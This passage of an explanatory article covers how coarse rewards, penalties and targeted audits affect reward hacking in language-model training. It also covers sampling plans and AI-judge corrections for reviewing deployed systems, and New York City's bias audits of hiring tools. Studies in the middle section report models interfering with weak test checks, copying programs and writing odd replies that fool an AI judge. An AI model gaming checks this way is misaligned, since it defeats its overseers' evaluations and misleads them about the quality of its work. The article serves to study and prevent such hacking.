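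They then trained the same language model with the four real reward models, at two strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and gave it three tests. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they report no significant difference in the other 14. One standard deviation is a loose criterion with only three runs per setting. In one comparison, the average score on a mathematics test was 51.6% with raw rewards and 33.4% with clustering, but they did not count this as a regression because the runs varied so much. One of the three clustering runs had mistakenly answered the example questions in its prompt, a fault that also occurred with raw rewards. Training on raw scores from a reward model called GRM lowered the mathematics score from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training with clustering lowered it only to 45.9%. Clustering lengthened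 training by about 15%. All these runs used one language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).

### When rounding removes something useful

A pass mark can also stop a model from improving. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that once an answer clears a single threshold, training gives no further reward for making it better. If the shop's vendor rewards every reply rated 6 or more out of 10, a 6 and a 9 get the same reward. When all the replies in a group reach 6, none has an advantage, and the model stops learning from that prompt. It may then do well at the chosen threshold but poorly at higher ones.

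A very high threshold causes the opposite problem. Some models in the maze experiment initially found a shortest path only once in 10,000 attempts. If only shortest paths earned a reward, about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the rest.

Intermediate reward levels can distinguish between attempts that would all fail under a pass/fail reward. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained models to click on the right button or icon in a screenshot. It used six reward levels, from −1 for a distant miss to 1 for a click near the centre of the target. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other seven attempts in its group. If all eight clicks miss, but one is close enough to get −0.1 while the rest get −1, the near miss has an advantage of 0.9.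 Under a pass/fail reward, all eight would have an advantage of zero.

Feizi and colleagues chose six reward levels because these worked better than the continuous and pass/fail rewards they had tried. They calculated distances from human labels of the screen, not with a reward model, so the six levels can't have beaten the continuous reward by removing a reward model's errors. The steps may have helped by rewarding a click just inside the target clearly more than one just outside, and by ignoring small differences among distant misses. The whole reinforcement-learning stage added only one to two percentage points to average accuracy, so the evidence for six levels in particular is modest.

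A continuous reward doesn't guarantee steady improvement either. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a model to rewrite slow programs, with a reward equal to the speed-up if the new program was correct and zero if it wasn't. At the start, 74.4% of its attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. When trained with either of two standard methods, GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of its answers were then correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster on average than the original.

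The paper's own method, TailRL, treats the continuous reward as a pass/fail test at every possible threshold and gives more weight to thresholds the model rarely reaches. At each threshold, the answers that clear it share one unit of credit. Suppose one group of answers has rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and another has 0, 1, 1 and 4. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, ordinary training gives the best answer in the second group ten times the advantage of a correct copy, which earns 1, in the first. TailRL gives it 28 times the advantage. With TailRL, the model's average reward rose to 2.92 during training, and the best of 1,024 attempts on new programs was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. More of the model's individual attempts were wrong because it kept trying risky rewrites.

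A simulator measured the speed-ups, so a program with an unusually high reward really was faster in the simulator. With a reward model, unusually high scores often go to answers that were lucky or overrated, as with the best of many leaderboard entries. Giving those answers more weight could make reward hacking worse. All four tasks in the paper had rewards that a program could calculate, so they don't show how TailRL would behave with a flawed reward model.

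A coarse reward doesn't prevent hacking either. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a chatbot for companionship with two yes/no rewards. One depended on whether an AI judge classified a reply as written by a person, and the other on whether a judge rated it more empathetic than a fixed reference answer. When they used general-purpose AI models to judge human likeness, the reward kept rising while the chatbot wrote strange replies that fooled the judge. Rounding couldn't have helped, because the verdict was wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a specialised judge instead, and kept the strange replies to test judges. A version given only isolated replies encouraged human-sounding answers that didn't fit the conversation, so they also trained one that was given the conversation.

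They also dropped prompts on which the chatbot consistently beat the reference answer, because nearly every answer would earn the same yes/no reward. When training the empathy judge, they combined coarse and fine scores by multiplying a yes/no mark for the right verdict by a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning, so well-written reasoning that led to the wrong verdict earned nothing.

Rounding helps when small score differences mostly reflect the reward model's biases, as they do among equally good replies, because it removes the reward for exploiting those biases. But a single pass mark hides real differences, such as those in running time or distance from a button. A developer could check which kind they have by showing people pairs of answers whose scores differ by less than one rounding step. If people prefer the higher-scoring answer only about half the time, rounding would lose little.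 Good average agreement with people is the usual basis for choosing an AI judge's scale, but it isn't enough to decide whether to round, because a small systematic bias can steer training while barely affecting agreement.

### Why a caught hack needs a penalty

If a hack earns full marks, rounding doesn't change its score, and the developer needs a better check. Extending the existing check becomes harder as models use more tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one aspect of quality and that pairs of tools can add more, such as whether the output of one is a suitable input for the next. If every pair adds one, five tools create at least 15 aspects and twenty tools create at least 210. An evaluator who built two checks per tool would cover two thirds of the aspects with five tools and less than a fifth with twenty.

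In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of strong checks during training. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who compared grading scales.) Their weak check is a test that the model can pass by interfering with it. Their strong check tests whether the answer solves the task, and they use it only on answers that pass the weak check. An answer that passes the weak check but fails the strong one is a hack. In the programming tasks they call LeetCode, passing the weak check earns a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure earns 0.5.

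Consider a group of 16 answers with four hacks and twelve ordinary failures. GRPO's advantages depend on what happens to the hacks.

| Treatment of the four hacks | Reward for each hack | Group average | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked | 3.5 | 1.25 | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Caught and marked as failures | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught and penalised | −2.5 | −0.25 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

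Marking the hacks as failures makes all 16 rewards equal, so this group pushes the model neither towards hacking nor away from it. The penalty in the last row is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, which exactly reverses the advantages. If the group contained some correct answers, marking the hacks as failures would discourage hacking a little, because the hacks' rewards would be below the group's average. But groups without a correct answer are common on hard problems.

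An unchecked hack also gains more when fewer answers in its group pass. If k of the K answers in a group pass the weak check and the rest get the ordinary failure reward, each pass has an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)].

In a group of 16 answers, each passing answer has a normalized advantage of 3.75 if only one passes, 1.68 if four pass, 0.56 if twelve pass and zero if all 16 pass.

If a second group has twelve hacks and four failures, the advantages of its hacks add up to 6.7 (12 × 0.56), the same total as in the first group (4 × 1.68). Checking the first group takes only four strong checks, compared with twelve for the second. If the developer checks the first group and penalises its hacks, their total becomes −6.7, which offsets the second group. If the developer only marks them as failures, the first group contributes nothing, and the second group's push of 6.7 towards hacking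 remains.

Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by number of weak passes and check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest, until the budget runs out. The budget is a fixed share of all weak passes, so they check less if hacking falls. Counting weak passes takes no extra work. They prove that, among plans that choose whole groups by their number of passes and use one fixed penalty, this order leaves the smallest expected total advantage on hacks. The proof assumes that checking a group with more passes is never worth more than checking one with fewer. This assumption can fail if hacks are concentrated in groups where most answers pass.

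### Targeted, random and full audits

The team tested this plan in two settings in which about a quarter of the answers were already hacks. In LeetCode, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 16 problems per step, with 16 answers each, and checked 33% of the weak passes. In Countdown-Code, where the model must reach a target number using given numbers, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 32 problems, with eight answers each, and checked 28%. Every run lasted 40 steps. The table shows the share of answers that were hacks in the last ten steps of the runs in which caught hacks received the penalty.

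| Which weak passes got a strong check | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | close to 0% (3 runs) | under 1% (3 runs) |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% (3 runs) | 50% (1 run) |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% (3 runs) | — |
| All of them | close to 0% (3 runs) | under 2% (3 runs) |
| None | 53% (1 run) | — |

In LeetCode, the targeted plan eliminated hacking within about ten steps and used 53% as many strong checks as the run with random groups. In Countdown-Code, the run with random groups used 69% more checks than the targeted plan because hacking spread and the number of weak passes stayed high.

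The deterrence rule for the shop's vendor helps explain why random checks failed. A LeetCode hack scores 3 points more than an ordinary failure but loses 6 if caught, so hacking scores better on average than failing until the audit rate reaches 50%. The threshold is the same in Countdown-Code, where the gain is 1 and the loss is 2. Both audit rates were well below 50%. The targeted plan used no more checks per weak pass, but it put them where an uncaught hack would have had the largest advantage. Its checks also found more hacks, with 55% to 63% catching one in the first five LeetCode steps, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups.

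Raising the penalty is less effective than the deterrence rule suggests, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In the group with four hacks and twelve failures, any reward below 0.5 for the caught hacks gives them practically the same advantage of −1.68. Li and colleagues tried a penalty of −11.5 and checked a random 40% of the weak passes. Hacking persisted in both runs that checked whole groups. Of the two runs that checked single answers, hacking stayed suppressed in one and climbed back to 13.7% in the other.

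Targeting the checks didn't work without a penalty for caught hacks. When the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and only marked caught hacks as failures, hacks still made up 46% of late answers, about the same as when they checked eight random groups. Adding the penalty reduced this to 0.04%. When they checked every weak pass but only marked caught hacks as failures, hacks still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of late answers in three runs.

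An answer can solve the problem and still interfere with the weak check. The strong check counts it as correct, so training also reinforces the interference. In LeetCode, between 84% and 95% of answers late in training interfered with the weak check when audits covered random groups, compared with less than 0.4% under the targeted plan. Counting only failed answers as hacks therefore understates how common the interference is.

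On new LeetCode problems, models from the random-group runs hacked in 49% to 62% of their answers, while models from the targeted runs hacked in 0.3% or less. The number of problems they solved did not detectably differ. In Countdown-Code, the targeted plan solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new problems than random groups did, in one run each. The targeted plan used 28% as many checks as a full audit, and its accuracy was 2.1 points lower in one run, equal in another and 2.2 points higher in the third.

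### An estimate that is right only on average

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026) also studied how to use a limited number of strong checks for coding models, but they recommend checking groups with more passes. Li and colleagues explain that Sakib's team wants to estimate precisely what rewards a full set of tests would give to a fixed collection of attempts, without training a model. Each weak pass is a reward that might be wrong, so skipping a group with twelve weak passes can add more uncertainty to the estimate than skipping a group with two. Someone trying to stop hacking cares more about how strongly training reinforces each missed hack, which is greatest in the group with fewer passes.

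The method corrects a checked group's advantages by more than a full audit would, to make up for the groups that nobody checks. In the group with four hacks, a full audit with the penalty changes each hack's advantage from +1.68 to −1.68, a change of −3.35. If each group has a 33% chance of being checked, the method divides that change by 0.33 and adds the result to the original +1.68, which gives each caught hack an advantage of about −8.5. The average over checked and unchecked cases is −1.68, the same as under a full audit. But any single update either discourages the hacks about five times as strongly as a full audit would or, two thirds of the time, reinforces them.

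When Li and colleagues used this correction in training, it also reduced hacking. Late in training, hack rates were between 0.35% and 2.19% in three Countdown-Code runs, and the correction closely matched the targeted plan in two of three LeetCode runs. But the Countdown-Code models' solve rate on new problems was 8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the targeted plan. A similar correction applied to the rewards of single answers lowered the rate by 6 to 12 points. A full audit did about as well as the targeted plan, so the loss came from random variation in the corrections and the choice of groups, not from the full-audit result they were meant to reproduce.

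In another run, the researchers kept Sakib and colleagues' correction but gave groups with fewer passes a higher chance of being checked. They chose those chances to reduce random variation in the advantages, so reducing that variation doesn't always mean checking groups with more passes more often. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within about a point of the targeted plan. The run used about 1,500 strong checks, but setting the chances took another 5,250 that the budget didn't include.

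### Small models and a reliable strong check

The targeted plan needed enough checks to work. In LeetCode it still worked when Li and colleagues checked 20% of the weak passes, but when they checked only 10%, hack rates late in training were 40% and 45% in two runs. With 10% still being checked, a heavier penalty reduced hacking to about 2% halfway through the run, but the rate was back up to 10% by the end and reached 45% within ten more steps when training continued. All the main runs lasted only 40 steps, so they don't show whether the other successes would have lasted.

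The researchers also tried to predict each run's outcome from the total advantage on hacks at the start of the run. The sign of this total correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or disappear in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 they had recorded predictions for beforehand. The size of the total was a less reliable predictor, since a more elaborate plan that produced a more negative total ended with hacks in 48% of answers, compared with 31% for the simpler plan.

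Both models are small by current standards, both settings involve short programs or sums, and hacking was already common when the audits began. It was also practical to run the strong checks on every answer, which made it possible to measure the hack rates. If a strong check requires an expert's time, a developer might not be able to recheck 20% of the answers that pass the weak check.

The analysis also assumes that the strong check is reliable. If it has a blind spot, hacks that exploit the blind spot keep their reward while training discourages the others, so the model may move towards them. The targeted plan also rechecks the answers for which a false alarm would do the most damage. When one answer in 16 is a correct solution to a hard problem, its advantage should be +3.75. If the strong check wrongly rejects it, the penalty changes its advantage to −3.75, and the model learns to avoid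 the only correct answer.

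## Human review of a deployed system: spreading a limited number of checks

Audits in training are meant to change how a model behaves. Once the shop's model is answering customers, the supervisor mainly wants to know how often it is wrong and to correct as many of the wrong answers as she can. Suppose the vendor has no bonus to earn and nobody is gaming the checks. The supervisor can read 500 of the day's 10,000 answers and has to choose which ones.

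The model outputs a confidence level with each answer. Suppose 9,000 answers have high confidence and 1% of them are wrong, while 1,000 have low confidence and 30% are wrong. That makes 90 errors in the first group and 300 in the second, an overall error rate of 3.9%. The supervisor knows the size of each group but not its error rate.

### Dividing 500 checks between two groups

If 3.9% of the system's answers are wrong, a reviewer who checks 500 answers at random will find about 20 errors. The standard error of her estimated error rate is √(0.039 × 0.961/500), or 0.87 percentage points.

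In *stratified sampling*, she draws a separate random sample from each group (or stratum) and weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers. The variance of the result is the sum over the groups of

π²S²/n,

where π is the group's share of all answers, n is the number of checks in it, and S is √[e(1 − e)] for a group with error rate e. S is largest when half the answers are wrong and zero when all or none are, because a group with no variation needs few checks. *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the total variance by giving each group the following number of checks:

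total checks × πS / (sum of πS over all groups).

Here πS is about 0.090 for the high-confidence group and 0.046 for the low-confidence group, so they get 331 and 169 checks.

| Plan | High-confidence checks | Low-confidence checks | Errors found | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 450 | about 50 | 20 | 0.87 |
| Proportional to group size | 450 | 50 | 20 | 0.77 |
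| Equal | 250 | 250 | 78 | 0.64 |
| Neyman | 331 | 169 | 54 | 0.61 |
| Mostly low-confidence | 115 | 385 | 117 | 0.87 |
| Only low-confidence | 0 | 500 | 150 | no overall estimate |

These figures leave out the finite-population correction, which reduces the standard error when a sample covers a sizeable part of the population. Including it would lower 0.87 to 0.84 and 0.61 to 0.58.

A simple random sample would need about 1,020 checks to match the precision of Neyman allocation. The fifth plan may still suit the shop better, because it is as precise as simple random sampling and finds six times as many errors. However, its 115 checks of the high-confidence group have a 31% chance of finding no errors. The usual formula would then give that group a standard error of zero, although by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 2.6%.

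The last plan finds the most errors, but it never samples the high-confidence group, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

### Weighting a targeted sample

Under Neyman allocation the supervisor might find 3 errors in the high-confidence group and 51 in the low-confidence group. Dividing these 54 errors by her 500 checks gives 10.8%, almost three times the true rate, because a third of her sample comes from the low-confidence group, which holds only a tenth of the answers.

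*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by counting each checked answer as 1/p answers, where p is the chance that it was selected. Each high-confidence answer had a 331 in 9,000 chance of being checked, so an error there counts as about 27 errors, while an error in the low-confidence group counts as about 6. The estimated total is 383 errors, or 3.8%.

With two groups, this is the same calculation as weighting by group size. It also works when every answer has its own chance of selection, such as one that rises with a risk score. But the supervisor has to record those chances when she draws the sample, and none of them can be zero. Very small chances make the estimate erratic. If she finds an error in an answer that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection, that error adds 500 to the estimated number of errors.

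### When the model's confidence is misleading

Neyman allocation depends on error rates that nobody knows before the audit. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested how much this matters. They asked ten models to answer up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and to state the probability, from 1 to 100, that each answer was right. They sorted the answers into at most five confidence bands. They had the answer key, so they could simulate 5,000 partial audits for each plan and compare the estimates with the true accuracy.

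For GPT-5.5, which got 80.5% of the questions right, the typical error with 200 labels was 4.56 points when every band got the same number of checks. It was 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with a Neyman allocation that used the true error rates. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.76 points, so proportional allocation needs roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same precision. An equal split would need more than three times as many labels as proportional allocation.

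The equal split did well in the shop because there were only two groups and the smaller one had most of the errors. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were in one or two bands, so an equal split used many of the labels on bands that hardly affected the total.

To approximate Neyman allocation without the true rates, Choi and colleagues check a pilot sample of ten answers from each band and use the results to divide the remaining checks. They add half an error and half a correct answer to each sample, because a band with no errors in its pilot would otherwise appear to have no variation. In the shop, there might be no errors among the ten high-confidence answers and three among the ten low-confidence ones. The method would then assign 385 of the remaining 480 checks to the high-confidence band and 95 to the low-confidence band, for a standard error of about 0.65 points, close to the best possible 0.61.

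Averaging the pilot results with the later ones would tend to make the error rate too low. A pilot with unusually many errors usually leads to more checks of that group, which pull its average back toward the true rate, while a pilot with unusually few leads to fewer checks, so its low result counts for more. Choi and colleagues instead count the errors found in the pilot directly and use only the second sample to estimate errors in the rest of the group.

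Stated confidence was often a poor guide to accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 points. The estimates were still right on average, because the method uses confidence only to form groups and gets the error rates from random checks. But they are less precise if confidence is uninformative. If both of the shop's groups had a 3.9% error rate, the standard error would be 0.97 points with the 331/169 split, 1.63 with the 115/385 split and 0.87 with proportional allocation. Proportional allocation is therefore the safer choice until the supervisor has evidence that the groups differ.

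All of these audits were simulations on multiple-choice questions with known answers. Choi and colleagues did not test open-ended answers or changes in the questions over time, and for their main results they treated human labels as always correct.

### Correcting an AI judge with a few human labels

The shop could also have an AI judge mark all 10,000 answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that an estimate from a small set of human labels varies a lot, while one from a judge's labels alone is biased.

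One remedy is to use the human labels to measure the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers, a share a of wrong ones and a share q of all answers, the true accuracy is (q − a)/(s − a). Choi and colleagues calculated whether this takes fewer human labels than checking answers directly. When eight models judged one another's MMLU-Pro answers, it did for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and on MMMU-Pro it did for none. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. A judge that accepts almost everything looks accurate when most answers are right, but s − a is then small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the estimate.

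*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the human labels as direct evidence of the error rate. The supervisor checks a random sample and calculates

λ × J(unchecked) + H(checked) − λ × J(checked),

where J is the error rate according to the judge, H is the error rate according to the supervisor, and λ sets how much the judge counts.

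Suppose the shop's judge flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The supervisor finds errors in 4.4% of her 500 answers, and the judge flags 5.0% of the same answers but only 4.2% of the other 9,500. Her sample seems to contain a higher share of wrong answers than the rest. The best λ for this judge is about 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5 × 4.2 + 4.4 − 0.5 × 5.0, or 4.0%. If the judge is too harsh everywhere, the excess appears in both J terms and cancels out.

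The gain depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With n human labels among N answers, the estimate is about as precise as one from

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

human labels alone. For the shop's judge ρ² is about 0.31, so 500 checks are worth about 710. Under the first method the same judge would make 500 labels worth only about 270, even if judging cost nothing and the labels were ideally divided between right and wrong answers.

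In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested prediction-powered inference on six collections of machine translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 human scores, added automatic scores for 800 other translations, and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems. With one automatic scorer based on a language model, nominal 95% intervals based on its scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered inference, which combines the human and automatic scores, produced intervals that contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

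When two systems are compared, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their automatic scores. Both systems should translate the same texts, because using different texts raised the variance of the combined estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the collection. Gao and colleagues also found that the standard significance test could produce too many false positives when there were few human labels.

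Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to work out when the method is worth using. With a ρ² of 0.4, each human label was worth about 1.5 labels without the method, and with a ρ² of 0.6, about 2.3. Below 0.2 there was little or no reliable gain. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The labels must come from a random sample, and the evaluator must not have used the same answers to improve the judge's prompt.

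A judge's ratings need the correction even when they agree closely with people's. When Arawjo ran ordinary tests on uncorrected ratings, false alarms were most common where agreement between judge and humans was between 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because such a judge's ratings have little random noise, so a small bias towards one system can look like a real difference.

Some judges fall below the useful range. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same answer as human voters in 68% of comparisons from Arena. If each side wins about half the time, that implies a ρ² of about 0.13, which is too low by Arawjo's rule.

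### Looking at the results along the way

So far the supervisor has fixed the number of checks in advance. In practice she may read answers one at a time and stop when she has seen enough. If she stops at the first error and divides one by the number of answers read, her estimate of the error rate will average about 13% when the true rate is 3.9%. If the first error is in the fifth answer, for example, she reports 20% and never reads the later answers that could lower the estimate.

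Significance tests have a similar problem. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the supervisor runs it once, at a sample size she chose beforehand. If she runs it at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. Using earlier results to choose which answer to read next creates further difficulties. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes a fixed sampling plan, although some recent versions allow adaptive ones.

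Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, offer a test that allows both early stopping and changes of target. It asks whether any sizeable group of answers falls below a required accuracy. Suppose the shop requires 90% accuracy in every group that makes up at least 5% of its traffic. The supervisor starts with one unit of imaginary money and does the following:

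1. Choose a group, using anything learned so far.
2. Draw a random answer from that group and check it.
3. If the answer is wrong, multiply the money by 3. If it is right, multiply it by 7/9.
4. Report a failing group if the money reaches 20. Otherwise, continue or stop.

Each multiplier is the probability of a result at 70% accuracy divided by its probability at 90% accuracy (0.3/0.1 for an error and 0.7/0.9 for a correct answer). If a group has exactly 90% accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If accuracy is higher, she loses money on average. Someone who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying her money by 20, whatever she bets on and whenever she stops. For a false-alarm rate of α, the target is 1/α. Statisticians call the running total an *e-process* and a test with this property *anytime-valid*.

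Five errors in the first 14 checks would be enough to reach 20. In the shop's low-confidence group, where 30% of answers are wrong, the supervisor would need roughly 20 checks. The result shows that some group fails the requirement, but it doesn't estimate the overall error rate, and if she moved between groups, it may not show which one fails.

The simple version works badly if she finds the weak group late. After 40 right answers in a row, she has about 0.00004 units left and would need a long run of errors to recover. So Zhou and colleagues also divide the starting money among bets that begin at different checks, so that some is left when a weakness appears. Their most successful version also adjusted the multipliers to the error rate seen so far.

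Showing that a system passes is harder than showing that it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can usefully declare a pass before the end of a preset search period. After that period, a second series of bets tests whether the groups the auditor is choosing fall below the requirement. A pass applies only to that auditor's way of searching. In simulations with science questions, fixed sampling plans often passed a model that had a weakness in chemistry.

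They also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the kind of information. The automated auditor wasn't given these categories, but it learned to concentrate its checks on those with low agreement. It needed fewer checks than the fixed plans designed without advance knowledge of them.

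### Testing a new version with old records

When the vendor updates the model, the shop still has records of the old version's conversations, which are useful if the new version faces similar situations and acts in similar ways. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) combines such records with a small number of new trials, or probes, to estimate a new system's average performance. The method weights each recorded step by d/q, where d is how often the new system would be in that situation and take that action, and q is how often the combined data contain it. The sum of d²/q over all situations and actions measures the mismatch between the data and the new system's behaviour, and equals 1 if they match exactly. The paper's bound on the squared error is proportional to this sum divided by the number of records.

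Suppose refunds come up in 1% of the old conversations but would come up in 20% of the new version's. With 900 old records, the mismatch is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or about 4.6. Adding 100 ordinary conversations with the new version reduces it to 2.0. Adding 100 refund conversations instead reduces it to about 1.1, because the old records contain too few of them.

An agent that takes many steps can reach some situations only through earlier actions, so an auditor can't always test a situation directly. The method therefore searches for a way of acting that leads the agent into the gaps in coverage, runs some probes and updates its estimates. It usually repeats this process for three rounds.

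In a small maze, combining 100 old records with five probes gave a mean squared error of 0.085, compared with 0.74 for running the new system five times and 8.8 for using the old records alone. With 200 probes, the combined method and running the new system were almost equally good. In a driving simulator based on real traffic records, combining 1,000 recorded drives with 50 probes gave a typical error of 0.011, compared with 0.023 when the probes only ran the new driver. Running the new driver was slightly better in one of the seven settings tested. The combined method requires knowing how likely the new system is to take each action, and it estimates average performance, so it may miss rare disasters. None of the experiments involved a language model.

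### Setting a rate when things change

The shop can set its checking rate by deciding how large a change it wants to notice and how soon. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled from 3.9% to 7.8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs about 195 random checks made after the change. That is 28 a day to notice within a week, or 195 a day to notice within a day. Noticing a rise to only 5% would take about 2,080 checks. If traffic doubles, the shop can keep the same number of daily checks and halve the share of traffic it audits. These numbers assume one test at the end of the period. A supervisor who looks at the results every day should use an anytime-valid test, which usually needs more checks to detect the same change.

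If the users change but the model doesn't, the shop may be able to reuse its earlier results. If the share of low-confidence answers rises from 10% to 20% and the error rate in each group stays the same, the overall error rate becomes 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. But new users may ask harder questions within each group, so the supervisor should keep checking some answers from both. A new product or language needs its own group, because if it accounts for 5% of traffic, 28 random checks a day will include only one or two of its answers.

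After a model update, the old error rates are less reliable, and so is any allocation based on them. The supervisor should return to proportional allocation or run a new pilot. A shop that uses prediction-powered inference also needs new human labels, because the judge may make different mistakes on the new version's answers. If 28 checks a day are normally enough, the shop could do 195 on the first day after each update and return to 28 if the error rate hasn't clearly risen.

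## New York City's yearly bias audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The law and the city's rule for applying it set both the interval between audits and a coarse measure of bias.

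### What the law requires

According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies to employers and employment agencies that use machine learning, statistical models or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

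Suppose one employer weights the tool's score at 50%, an interview at 30% and experience at 20%. The law covers that employer. If another employer using the same tool weights the interview at 40%, the score at 35% and experience at 25%, the law would not apply to it unless the score could overrule the other factors.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, during the audit. For tools that pick candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

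selection rate = candidates in the group who move forward / candidates in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

In an example from the rule, 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) move forward. White applicants have the highest rate, so the auditor divides the Black applicants' rate by theirs to get an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. These ratios compare how often each group moves forward and don't measure whether the tool picks good candidates.

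The ratio is unstable for small groups. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men, the group with the highest selection rate. If one more woman moved forward, the ratio would rise to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still reports the group's size and rate.

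The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Wright and colleagues give the penalties as $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and note that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting. A single violation lasting a year would cost the employer at most $547,500.

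Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires only that employers publish the number. US regulators, by contrast, have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*.

### Half the applicants are above the median

Many tools only give each candidate a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Recording only whether each score is above the median loses some information about group averages. A bigger problem is that few employers set their cutoff at the median.

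Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only applicants who score at least 85, and only 150 men and 50 women do. The interview rates are therefore 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same centre, these rates mean the men's scores are about 1.6 times as spread out as the women's.

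The cut-off matters even when the spreads are equal. In the next table, one group's average is 0.28 standard deviations below the other's, and the groups are the same size.

| Who moves forward | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 92.4% | 87.6% | 0.95 |
| Top 50% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 0.61 |

An audit under the city's rule would report 0.80 to all three employers. That figure overstates the gap for the first and understates it for the third.

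The median still has practical advantages for a regulator. The auditor doesn't need to know any employer's cut-off, and can use the same formula for tools with different scales and for data pooled from several employers. The Department says its calculations are consistent with the federal guidelines on hiring tests, so employers and their lawyers already know the basic method.

A median cut also needs fewer applicants. Suppose a tool treats men and women alike, and 200 of each apply. If the auditor counts the top half, chance alone produces a ratio below 0.8 in about 2% of audits. If the auditor counts only the top tenth, chance does so in about 40%. The top-tenth cut would need about nine times as many applicants to match the median cut's precision.

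In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median an unrealistic cut-off. They recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the distribution of scores and explain how they combined data from different employers. This would require either each employer's cut-off or the scores themselves, broken down by group. A smaller change would be to add the ratio at the employer's own cut-off wherever there are enough applicants to estimate it.

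### What employers published

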